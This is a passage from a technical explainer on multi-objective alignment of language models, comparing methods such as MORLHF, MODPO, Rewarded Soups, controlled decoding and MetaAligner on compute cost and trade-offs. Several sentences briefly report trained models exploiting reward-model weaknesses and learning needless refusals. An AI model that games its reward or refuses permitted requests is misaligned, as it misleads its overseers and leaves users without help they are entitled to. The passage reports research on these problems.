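Settings that work for one weight vector may not work for another. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.65, close to the rank correlation that Lee and colleagues measured. With all the weight on one objective, the total reward also has a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, the two scores partly cancel, and the standard deviation is

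$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 - 2(0.5)(0.5)(0.65)} \approx 0.42.$$

The same $\beta$ therefore constrains the policy more than twice as strongly, relative to the differences in reward. A developer who tries six combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ at each of eleven weight settings needs 66 runs.

### MODPO makes each run cheaper

Zhou and colleagues cut the cost of a run by removing reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), trains the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for a single objective.

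The derivation starts from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ for a given weight vector. Taking logarithms of its formula gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Suppose people have compared pairs of responses on objective $k$. Moving the other objectives to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ isolates the score for that objective:

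$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{m\neq k} w_m r_m(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Both answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can calculate, cancels. Putting the difference into the usual loss for reward models, with the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the MODPO loss:

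$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right] - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{m\neq k} w_m\big[r_m(x,y^+) - r_m(x,y^-)\big]\right).$$

With one objective, $w_k = 1$ and the last sum disappears, which leaves the DPO loss.

For example, suppose 70% of labelers find one response more helpful than another, so its helpfulness score is about 0.85 higher, but the harmlessness model scores it one point lower. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-odds of the more helpful response, which is the difference in square brackets that involves the policy. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when $0.2\Delta + 1 = 0.85$, so $\Delta = -0.75$. The odds of the more helpful response fall to about 47% of their original value because it is less harmless by more than it is more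 helpful. MORLHF has the same optimum, since $(0.5\times 0.85 - 0.5\times 1)/0.1$ is also −0.75.

MODPO needs no critic and generates no responses during training. Since the pairs never change, a developer can calculate the reward differences and the reference model's probabilities once and store them. The loss divides by $w_k$, so it does not work when that weight is zero. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, the harmlessness reward came from a language model trained with DPO, which could itself cover this case by serving as the model with all the weight on harmlessness.

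In these 2024 results, training one model for the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. For question answering, it took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours, respectively. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and the team trained them with LoRA on A100 GPUs. The figures cover only language model training, since all weight settings can share the reward models.

MODPO's results were at least as good as MORLHF's in these experiments. On the safety task, MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that MORLHF may have done better on harmlessness because models easily learn to refuse during reinforcement learning. MODPO did better on question answering, possibly because the relevance and factuality rewards take only two values for each piece of text, which makes MORLHF's PPO updates noisier.

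MODPO's results were more mixed in tests by Yang and colleagues, who developed the competing method *Rewards-in-Context*. MODPO could trade helpfulness against harmlessness but failed to balance two objectives when summarising Reddit posts. MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum in theory, but a policy trained on a fixed dataset gets no direct feedback on good responses missing from that dataset.

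The weights appear in the MODPO loss, so each new weight vector still needs its own training run. Training six safety settings takes about 24 GPU hours with MODPO, compared with 83 for multi-objective RLHF, and training twelve with MODPO takes about 48.

### How the number of settings grows

Suppose every weight must be a multiple of $1/n$. Choosing a weight vector then means sharing out $n$ equal portions among $M$ objectives. Each choice corresponds to a row of $n$ dots with $M-1$ bars that separate one objective's portion from the next. The number of weight settings is the number of ways to place the bars:

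$$K = \binom{n+M-1}{M-1}.$$

For steps of 0.1, $n = 10$. The last column below is based on an assumed 9.27 A100 hours per run, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with two objectives, and excludes the extra time that more reward models would take.

| Objectives | Settings, step 0.25 | Settings, step 0.1 | Step 0.1, no zero weights | A100 hours, all settings at step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 102 |
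| 3 | 15 | 66 | 36 | 612 |
| 4 | 35 | 286 | 84 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 70 | 1,001 | 126 | 9,277 |

Most settings for five objectives give at least one of them a weight of zero. A developer who wants every weight to be at least 0.1 needs 126 runs instead of 1,001, which is still a lot. MODPO would cut the compute by a factor of about 3.5, but going from two objectives to three multiplies the number of settings by six.

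Researchers rarely train the full grid. With three objectives, Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third, which gives 10 settings. Yang and colleagues evaluated *Rewards-in-Context* at 13 settings but trained MORLHF only with equal weights, because of its cost. With two objectives, they trained MORLHF at five settings and tested *Rewards-in-Context* in steps of 0.1. These differences make the published fronts harder to compare, because a method tested at more settings can show results in parts of the front that MORLHF might also have reached.

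### What the published GPU hours measure

Newer methods can serve many weight settings after one or a few training runs, so how much compute they save over MORLHF depends on how many settings are compared. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC) trains one model to follow target scores written in the prompt. Yang and colleagues report that RiC uses about 10% of the GPU hours that MORLHF does.

In a 2024 experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness with the HH-RLHF dataset, MORLHF took 1,477.1 hours on V100 GPUs for five weight settings, or about 295 hours per setting. Rewarded Soups, which trains one expert per objective and averages their parameters, took 622.7 hours. RiC took 54.0 hours with only its first stage of supervised training, 103.6 hours with one further round of training on its own responses, and 153.2 hours with two such rounds.

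The totals for MORLHF and Rewarded Soups are consistent with about 53 hours of supervised training, done once, plus about 285 hours for each PPO run. This breakdown is probably right, because the supervised stage of RiC had the same number of steps and took 54 hours. MORLHF with $K$ weight settings would then take about $53 + 285K$ hours. RiC with two further rounds would take 45% as long as MORLHF with one setting, 10% as long as with five, and 5% as long as with eleven.

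Lee and colleagues published a newer comparison in October 2026, using harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. MORLHF took 101.94 A100 hours for eleven settings, or 9.27 per setting. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues developed, and Panacea each train one model that takes the weights as an input. The table also shows how the comparison would change if MORLHF covered fewer settings.

| Method | A100 hours | Share of MORLHF, 1 setting | 3 settings | 5 settings | 11 settings |
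|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 200% | 67% | 40% | 18% |
| RiC | 20.12 | 217% | 72% | 43% | 20% |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 220% | 73% | 44% | 20% |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 97% | 32% | 19% | 9% |

MAESTRO takes about as much training time as one MORLHF run, so nearly all of its saving comes from replacing eleven runs with one. Rewarded Soups takes as much time as two MORLHF runs because it trains two experts. RiC and Panacea save time only if a developer wants at least three weight settings.

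With five settings, RiC takes 10% of the time of MORLHF in the first comparison and 43% in the second. Much of the gap comes from dataset size. In both papers, RiC gets 20,000 steps of supervised training before any further rounds, while a PPO run goes through the training prompts once. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 prompts and BeaverTails about 30,000, so PPO takes much less time on BeaverTails, while RiC's training time is nearly unchanged. A developer with a small set of prompts can expect RiC to save much less than the 90% in the first comparison.

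The second comparison may also slightly favour the PPO-based methods, because their totals do not seem to include the supervised training that produces their starting model. Yang and colleagues designed RiC to train the base model directly, so its total may include work that the other totals omit.

The GPU time for a single MORLHF run varies widely between papers. A run took about 285 V100 hours in the *Rewards-in-Context* experiments, roughly thirty times the 9.27 A100 hours in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The larger dataset in *Rewards-in-Context* accounts for a factor of about five, and differences in hardware and software probably account for the rest. Zhou and colleagues' safety runs also used A100 GPUs, LoRA and BeaverTails, but took 13.8 hours with only about 8,000 training examples. GPU hours from different papers are therefore not a reliable way to rank methods.

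Another large reported saving comes partly from comparing models of different sizes. Yang and colleagues report that MetaAligner, a separate model they developed to rewrite an existing model's responses, saves up to 93.63% of GPU training hours. This compares 120.48 hours for a MetaAligner with 1.1 billion parameters to 1,892.3 hours for MORLHF on a model with 7 billion, each summed over several datasets. A MetaAligner with 7 billion parameters took 242.68 hours, a saving of 87%. These figures exclude the computation that rewriting adds to every response after deployment. MODPO took 405.9 hours in the same comparison, so MORLHF used 4.7 times as many GPU hours as MODPO, compared with about 3.5 times in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

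### Are a few settings enough?

A company that offers one assistant with one policy on harmful requests needs one weight setting, and a product with strict, balanced and permissive modes needs three. In Lee and colleagues' setup, three MORLHF runs would take about 28 A100 hours, not much more than RiC or Panacea. The company would also need trial runs to find the right weights, and these may take more GPU time than the three final runs.

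Objectives that barely conflict, like the summarisation rewards described earlier, also need few settings. For other objectives, a developer who wants a smooth range of trade-offs can save some runs by adding weights only where neighbouring models differ a lot. In the previous section's example with responses A, C and D, the eleven evenly spaced settings leave a jump of 0.69 in average helpfulness between weights of 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer instead starts with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 and keeps adding a setting halfway across the interval with the largest jump, the settings after nine runs are 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.5, 0.5625, 0.625, 0.75 and 1, and the largest jump is 0.49. This saves two runs, but the developer still has to train nine models and wait for some runs to finish before choosing the next weights.

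The runs may also have to be repeated. Yang and colleagues point out in the MetaAligner paper that methods that change a model's own parameters have to start again with every new base model. Under MORLHF, a developer who serves eleven weight settings needs eleven new runs for each new base model. Replacing a reward model also means retraining every model that was trained with a nonzero weight on it.

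Whether training a separate model for every weight vector is practical depends mostly on scale. Lee and colleagues' eleven runs amount to only about 13 hours on eight GPUs, although they call the approach computationally prohibitive. If compute grows in proportion to model size and response length, one run with a model 100 times larger and responses 100 times longer would take about 93,000 A100 hours. That is four days on 1,000 GPUs, and eleven runs would take six weeks on the same GPUs.

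## How far can a deployed model depart from the weights it was trained on?

A developer who pays for only one training run may want a different balance later, for example after complaints that the model refuses too often. The weight vector is not an input to the model, so the released model has no setting that changes it.

### What stays fixed

A model has one average helpfulness score and one average harmlessness score, so it occupies a single point on a plot of the two. It may still answer a question about yogurt and refuse one about bombs, because the two reward models score those responses differently. But the exchange rate between the scores stays fixed. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, training treats one point of helpfulness as worth four points of harmlessness on every prompt, and a primary school and a security company that use the model get the same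 rate.

Sampling settings don't change this rate either. Many services let users choose a temperature, and a low temperature makes likely tokens more likely. If a temperature $T$ acted on whole responses, it would raise each response's probability to the power $1/T$. That would multiply every $w_m/\beta$ by $1/T$ and leave the ratio between the weights unchanged. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, so this is only approximately true.

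The formula for the ideal policy shows how large a correction a new weight vector $\mathbf{w}'$ would need. Dividing the ideal policy for $\mathbf{w}'$ by the one for $\mathbf{w}$ cancels the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}'}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mathbf{w}'-\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Responses A and C from the earlier example score (2, 0) and (0, 2) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With $\beta = 0.2$, moving from equal weights to (0.6, 0.4) requires multiplying the odds of A against C by $e^2 \approx 7$. Moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) requires multiplying the odds of C against A by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. It is therefore far more realistic to adjust a model's priorities slightly from outside than to reverse them.

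### A theorem about lost flexibility

Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that, if $\beta$ is small enough, an idealised selector achieves a strictly higher average score than a model trained for a fixed weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. The selector learns which weights the user wants and then returns the best of all the possible responses. The proof covers a single prompt with a finite number of possible responses, each with a score from 0 to 1 on every objective. It assumes that the trained model is exactly the ideal policy for $\mathbf{w}$, that users may want a different vector $\mathbf{w}'$ at deployment, and that each of the two vectors has its own single best response.

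The proof takes $\beta$ toward zero. If a response scores $d$ points below the best one under $\mathbf{w}$, training multiplies its odds against the best one by $e^{-d/\beta}$, which approaches zero. The model therefore gives the best response for $\mathbf{w}$ almost every time, and its average score under $\mathbf{w}'$ approaches that response's score, which is lower than that of the best response for $\mathbf{w}'$.

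The table applies this to responses A, B and C, which the reference model is equally likely to give. All the scores use the new weights, (0.2, 0.8). They run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, but halving both the scores and $\beta$ would give the same policies.

| β | Model trained for (0.8, 0.2) | Model trained for (0.2, 0.8) | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no RL | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
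| 1 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The selector outperforms any model that ever gives a response other than the best one, including the reference model and a model trained for the right weights. The strict inequality in the theorem therefore holds at every positive $\beta$, so by itself it is a poor measure of the harm from training on the wrong weights. The second column of the table is a better measure. Under the new weights, the model trained for (0.8, 0.2) does worse than the reference model did before reinforcement learning, and the gap widens as the KL penalty weakens.

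The loss also depends on how far the user's preferred reward weights are from those used in training. Response A is still the best for any helpfulness weight above 0.6, so a user who wants (0.7, 0.3) loses almost nothing with a model trained for (0.8, 0.2).

Gans recommends keeping a broadly capable model and applying preferences after generation if the objectives may change. This takes extra computation for every response, and Gans accepts that training on fixed weights can be better when there is time to draw only a few samples. For developers in that position who are unsure of the weights, Gans suggests a larger KL penalty, so that the model can still produce more of the alternative responses.

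### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to get a different balance from a deployed model is to ask for it in the prompt. Whether this works depends partly on what the reward models learned to reward. If the helpfulness model gives high scores for following instructions, complying with a request for extra caution raises both the helpfulness and safety scores, whereas complying with a request for less caution raises the helpfulness score but lowers the safety score. It is therefore probably easier for users to prompt a model to be more cautious than to be less cautious.

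Lee and colleagues prompted a supervised fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model with instructions such as to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The model had not been trained to follow such percentages, and its responses barely changed. Their scores spanned a range one-fifth to one-quarter as wide as those of a model that had been trained to follow percentages, though on a different pair of objectives. For the test on humour and helpfulness, for example, the second model had been trained on harmlessness and helpfulness. It had therefore already been trained on one of the tested objectives, which makes the comparison slightly less striking. Llama-2-7B also dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better.

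Tests show that stronger models respond to prompts, but not precisely. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and scored the results from 0 to 1 on four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. In each of the 2,048 requests, they named three properties to change, in words such as "slightly more formal", and the model was supposed to keep the fourth the same.

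The median rewrite by Llama-3.3-70B landed 0.452 from its target, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen values. Larger models judged the size of a requested change better, but they all made unrequested changes too. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest side effects of the Llama models, but the unrequested part of its movement was still 0.718 times as long as the whole movement, which means it moved about 46 degrees off the requested direction. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and several other models showed similar trends, and instructions to leave everything else alone barely helped.

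These side effects matter for trade-offs because asking for more of one quality may shift the others by an unknown amount. But style is easier to measure than helpfulness or harmlessness, and some of the error comes from the test itself because "slightly" has no exact meaning. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested both naming preferences in the prompt and stating their weights. In the naming test, each question came with four preferences, such as a concise style or an explanation for beginners, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each one. Adding the preferences to the prompt raised the share of answers scoring at least 3 on all four from 43% to 70% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 14% to 19% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The ability to follow stated preferences thus seems to grow quickly with model size.

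Stating the weights in the prompt worked less well. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour this way, Qwen3-8B scored high on both, but its results were poorly spread along the front. Separate MORLHF models gave a smooth, evenly spread front at generally lower scores. Luo and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between training and test data lowered the trained models' scores, and also found trained models exploiting weaknesses in the reward models. A capable model can thus give good answers when prompted and still not respond reliably when a stated weight changes from 60% to 80%.

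None of these experiments prompted a model trained with MORLHF on lopsided reward weights. Such a model may be harder to redirect because training has made alternative responses rare. Developers can also train a model to read reward weights from its prompt, but this requires a different training procedure.

### Choosing among several responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling applies new reward weights without further training. The frozen model generates $n$ responses to the same prompt, and each reward model scores all of them. The service then computes each response's weighted sum with the user's weights and returns the response with the highest total. If the weights change, the service can reuse responses it has already scored.

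Choosing the best of 16 candidates requires generating 16 times as much text as a single response, but the delay can grow by less than that because a GPU can generate the candidates in parallel. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) measured 1.0 second per 100 tokens for the best of 16 responses from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 0.32 seconds for a single response.

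Best-of-$n$ can return only what the model writes. If the wanted response has probability $p$, at least one of $n$ samples contains it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Under weights of (0.8, 0.2) and $\beta = 0.2$, response C has a probability of 0.22%. A user who wants weights of (0.2, 0.8) has a 3.4% chance of finding it among 16 samples, and needs about 320 samples for a 50% chance. Choosing the best of 16 samples still helps, because 84% of the time the best one is the balanced response, B. The average score under the new weights rises from 0.50 to 1.11, though a model trained for those weights would score 1.55.

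Sampling from the reference model works much better in this example, since eight samples have a 96% chance of including C. A developer who expects the weights to change a lot should therefore keep the reference model as well as the trained one. For small changes, the trained model is usually better to sample from, since a real reference model may rarely produce anything that scores well on either objective.

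Chang and colleagues used a version of best-of-$n$ sampling that picked the rewrite closest to the requested target. This clearly reduced the errors, so the models could produce better rewrites than they usually did, but it required many samples. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning brought a Llama-3.1-8B model to about the level of the best of 128 samples. This illustrates how a training run can replace computation that selection would repeat for every request.

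Selection also reproduces the reward models' errors. The more candidates a service scores, the more likely it is to find one that a reward model overrates, such as a needless refusal.

### Guiding the response as the model writes it

A service can also compare partial responses and continue only the promising ones. This requires an estimate of the final score from an unfinished text, much like the prediction a critic makes in PPO. Son and colleagues had the reference model write several responses to each training prompt, scored the finished responses, and trained one value function per objective to predict the final score from each beginning. If $V_m(x,s,z)$ is the predicted score for objective $m$ after adding a block of text $z$ to the unfinished response $s$, the ideal way to choose the next block is

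$$\pi(z\mid x,s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_m w_m V_m(x,s,z)\right).$$

The weights appear only in this calculation, so they can change with every request. In practice, the model generates 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, the service keeps the one with the highest weighted value, and the process repeats. This procedure is called controlled decoding. For a 128-token response, it chooses a block eight times and generates about as much text as best-of-16, which chooses once among 16 full responses.

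The extra choices don't always help, because a refusal usually starts in the first few words. If a suitable response must begin in the first block and the model begins that way 0.22% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 candidates does is again 3.4%.

Son and colleagues propose robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which computes its own weights for each block instead of using the user's. It picks the weights that make the expected reward lowest, to protect the most neglected objective. The baselines include controlled decoding with equal weights, so the experiments also show how decoding with chosen weights can perform. GPT-4o judged harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and a response won if its weaker score beat the weaker score of the unmodified model's response. Decoding with equal weights won 57.6% of comparisons and RMOD won 59.1%, while a model trained with GRPO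 on the equally weighted rewards won 54.6%. The trained model had drifted very far from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 336 against at most 28 for either decoding method, so a better-tuned training run might have closed the gap.

Controlled decoding took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens and RMOD took 3.28, about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Both were also three times slower than best-of-16 because they have to score candidates after every block. Son and colleagues recovered the normal speed by fine-tuning the model on RMOD's outputs, and the fine-tuned model won 57.9% of comparisons. But fine-tuning fixes the balance between objectives in the weights again.

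In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) guided models at natural breaks, such as the end of a reasoning step or a tutoring turn. At each break, a process reward model, which scores unfinished answers, picked the best candidate. The table shows results for an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on a scale from 0 to 1.

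| Guidance | Maths accuracy | Maths engagement | Tutoring accuracy | Tutoring engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.685 | 0.513 | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Accuracy | 0.763 | 0.472 | 0.713 | 0.266 |
| Engagement | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.466 |

Guidance reliably improved its target objective. Guidance towards accuracy cut engagement in tutoring by about a fifth, although Shen and colleagues describe the scores for untargeted objectives as staying close to their original levels. Each run used only one objective, so these results show the two ends of a trade-off but not the settings between them.

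The same guidance worked on a model already trained on both objectives with a form of DPO. It raised mathematics accuracy from 0.725 to 0.800 and lowered engagement only from 0.873 to 0.855. This is encouraging for developers who want to adjust a trained model, although this model was trained with equal emphasis on both objectives, which probably left it with more alternatives than a lopsided MORLHF run would. On 50 mathematics problems with five candidates per step, guided decoding took 39.08 seconds, compared with 9.72 for random sampling.

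MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, needs no reward models or value functions. For each objective $k$, the model predicts the next token twice, once with an instruction $c_k$ such as "use concise language" and once without it. The surrogate reward for a token $a$ is

$$\hat r_k(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,s,c_k)}{\pi(a\mid x,s)}.$$

A token that becomes more likely under the instruction gets a positive reward. MATO multiplies together the token probabilities under the different instructions, each raised to the power of that instruction's weight, and the probabilities under a prompt that contains all the instructions. It then amplifies the result in up to 80 small update steps per token. Because it raises token probabilities directly, it can make an unlikely opening common even if that opening has never appeared in a sample.

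MATO depends on the model responding to instructions. If an instruction hardly changes the model's predictions, as with Llama-2-7B in the test by Lee and colleagues, the surrogate rewards are close to zero and MATO has little to amplify. For Qwen3-8B, MATO raised the average preference score from 4.19 with an ordinary prompt to 4.30, and the lowest of the four scores from 3.23 to 3.42. These gains are modest, but MATO produced a much better spread front for helpfulness and humour than prompts alone did.

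MATO also changes the user's weights as it writes, by giving more weight to objectives with low accumulated rewards:

$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k^{\text{user}}\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau},$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the accumulated surrogate reward and $\tau$ controls how freely the weights move. With $\tau = 1$, the value in the experiments, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.35 if its objective is two points ahead of the only other one. This suits a user who fears that the model will neglect an objective, but someone who deliberately chose 80:20 may not want it.

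Luo and colleagues report 0.16 seconds per token for MATO and 0.05 for MORLHF models, which took 143.77 hours to train. If all these times are for the same hardware, MATO's extra 0.11 seconds per token add up to the full training time after about 4.7 million tokens, or 37,000 responses of 128 tokens. A busy service would reach that total quickly, but someone who wants an unusual balance for a few hundred responses would stay well below it.

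### Rewriting the response with a second model

A second model can produce text that the first would almost never generate. MetaAligner, a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, takes an answer and a list of objectives and generates an improved version. It needs only the answer's text from the first model, so it also works with models whose parameters are not public.

MetaAligner is trained on pairs of responses with a separate preference for each objective. If one response is more harmless and the other is funnier, the pair yields two examples. The model learns to turn the funnier response into the more harmless one when the instruction names harmlessness, and to do the reverse when it names humour. Before this stage, it is trained to copy answers and to rewrite answers into equally good ones.

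Yang and colleagues tested MetaAligner on ten models and had GPT-4 compare each answer with the one in the dataset. On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner raised the win rates of Llama-2-Chat-7B by 25 percentage points for harmlessness, 27 for helpfulness and 21 for humour. A small rewriter could worsen a strong model's answers. The version with 1.1 billion parameters lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness win rate by 4 points, while the one with 13 billion raised it by 21.

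Even when the instruction named only one objective, scores on the others usually rose too, which shows that the answers got better overall rather than trading one objective for another. Some conflicts did appear when Yang and colleagues added objectives that were absent from training. Asking for fairness, for example, made answers less readable and less factual. The instruction can name objectives but can't weight them, so a user can ask for harmlessness and helpfulness but can't set the balance at 80% and 20%.

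Rewriting also adds a delay, because MetaAligner can't start until the first model has finished. If the two models are about the same size and write answers of about the same length, the total time roughly doubles, and the user sees nothing during the first half.

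## Can separately trained models be combined to avoid retraining?

A developer can train one expert model per objective and combine the experts to produce all the other trade-offs, instead of training a model for every weight vector. This takes two training runs for two objectives and three for three, whereas MORLHF with weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 and 66. A developer who replaces a reward model has to retrain only the expert trained with it.

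### Averaging the experts' parameters

Rewarded Soups, the 2023 method by Rame and colleagues, averages the experts' parameters in proportion to the weight vector:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta_m.$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for all the parameters of the expert for objective $m$. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness expert and 0.10 in the harmlessness expert, weights of (0.8, 0.2) set it to 0.26 in the combined model. The result is one ordinary model that runs as fast as either expert.

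It is surprising that this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, a network might have two hidden units. One passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, and the output is the first minus the second, so the network returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the two units rearranges the parameters but doesn't change the output. But averaging the parameters of the original and the swapped copy makes every parameter zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

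Experts that start from the same model mostly avoid this problem, because training moves them only a short way from a common point. Rame and colleagues assume a property called linear mode connectivity. If $J_k(\theta)$ is the average score on objective $k$ of the model with parameters $\theta$, the assumption is that for every objective and every weight vector

$$J_k\Big(\sum_m w_m\theta_m\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_m w_m\,J_k(\theta_m).$$

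If the two experts have average scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the model halfway between them must score at least 1 on both objectives. This is a modest requirement, because sending each request to one of the two experts at random would give the same averages. The more ambitious hypothesis is that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front that the training procedure can reach. Rame and colleagues tested this by comparing the averaged models with MORLHF.

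Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and LoRA to summarise texts, using one reward for completeness and one for factuality. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The more common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of objective space that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while MORLHF scored 0.340 and 1.186. Rewarded Soups therefore nearly matched MORLHF with two training runs instead of a whole series, and averaging still worked when training on the news task was twice as long.

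However, these were easy cases because the two reward models are the summarisation pair that Lee and colleagues found to be almost unrelated. In Rame and colleagues' chat and question-answering experiments, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers built them.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula to suit individual tastes. The team trained six experts from Tulu-7B in three opposing pairs: simple or expert-level, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Averaging one expert from each pair covers eight combinations. Adding a sassy and a sarcastic style took two more runs and raised the total to sixteen. The main comparison was with a single model trained on all eight original combinations, with the desired one specified in the prompt. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 53.0% of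 comparisons that had a winner, but human judges preferred them in only 43.8%. The team did not train separate MORLHF models, so it could not compare the averaged models with them.

### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) combines the experts' predictions without changing their parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* from the closed form of the ideal policy. When objective $m$ has all the weight, that policy is $\pi_m(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_m(x,y)/\beta}/Z_m(x)$.

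Raising each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(y\mid x)^{w_m} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{w_1+\dots+w_M}\;e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_m Z_m(x)^{w_m}}.$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference probability appears to the first power. The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The result is exactly the ideal MORLHF policy for $\mathbf{w}$. The product we rescaled is called a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. In the ideal case, $M$ experts are therefore enough to compute the policy for any weight vector.

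The experts must share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. If the helpfulness expert used $\beta = 0.1$ and the harmlessness expert used 0.2, equal weights would multiply the helpfulness score by 5 and the harmlessness score by 2.5. The combination would behave as if the weights were (2/3, 1/3).

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which responses A, B and C score (2, 0), (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 2), with $\beta = 0.2$ and equal reference probabilities.

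| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| Harmlessness expert | 0.004% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Random choice of expert | 49.1% | 1.8% | 49.1% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

Each expert gives the balanced response only 1.8% of the time, but it becomes the most common response in the geometric mean because each expert almost never gives the other's top response. The last row matches the ideal policy for equal weights in the earlier table.

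The result in this example depends on the tiny probabilities, which reinforcement learning is unlikely to make accurate because an expert almost never produces such responses during training. If the harmlessness expert gave A a probability of 0.04% instead of 0.004%, A would overtake B, 46% to 40%. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect experts is at most $2e^{C}$ times the largest error in any log-probability, where $C$ limits the KL divergence of the reference model from the experts. In the example, $C$ is about 3.6 and the factor is about 72, so the bound is only helpful for experts that stay close to the reference model.

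### Why MOD is approximate and slow

The derivation concerns whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. MOD multiplies the experts' probabilities for the next token and picks the token with the highest product. If $s$ is the text so far, including the prompt, the exact probability of the next token $a$ would be

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\prod_m \pi_m(a\mid s)^{w_m}\;\cdot\;\sum_{z}\prod_m \pi_m(z\mid s,a)^{w_m},$$

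where $z$ runs over every possible continuation. The sum equals 1 if the experts would all continue in the same way, and it approaches 0 as their continuations diverge. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, so MOD leaves it out and overrates openings that lead to disagreement.

Suppose two experts each start half their answers with "Check" and half with "Sure". After "Check", both always write the same thing. After "Sure", one writes a recipe 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the sum over continuations is 1 after "Check" and $2\sqrt{0.99\times 0.01}\approx 0.2$ after "Sure". The exact policy therefore starts with "Check" 83% of the time, while the token-level product starts with it 50% of the time.

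MOD also has to run every expert for each token, because each expert uses its own parameters to compute next-token probabilities. A 128-token response from two experts takes 256 forward passes instead of 128. Running the experts in parallel on separate GPUs limits the delay but not the total computation. All the experts must also stay in memory, although LoRA experts can share one copy of the original model.

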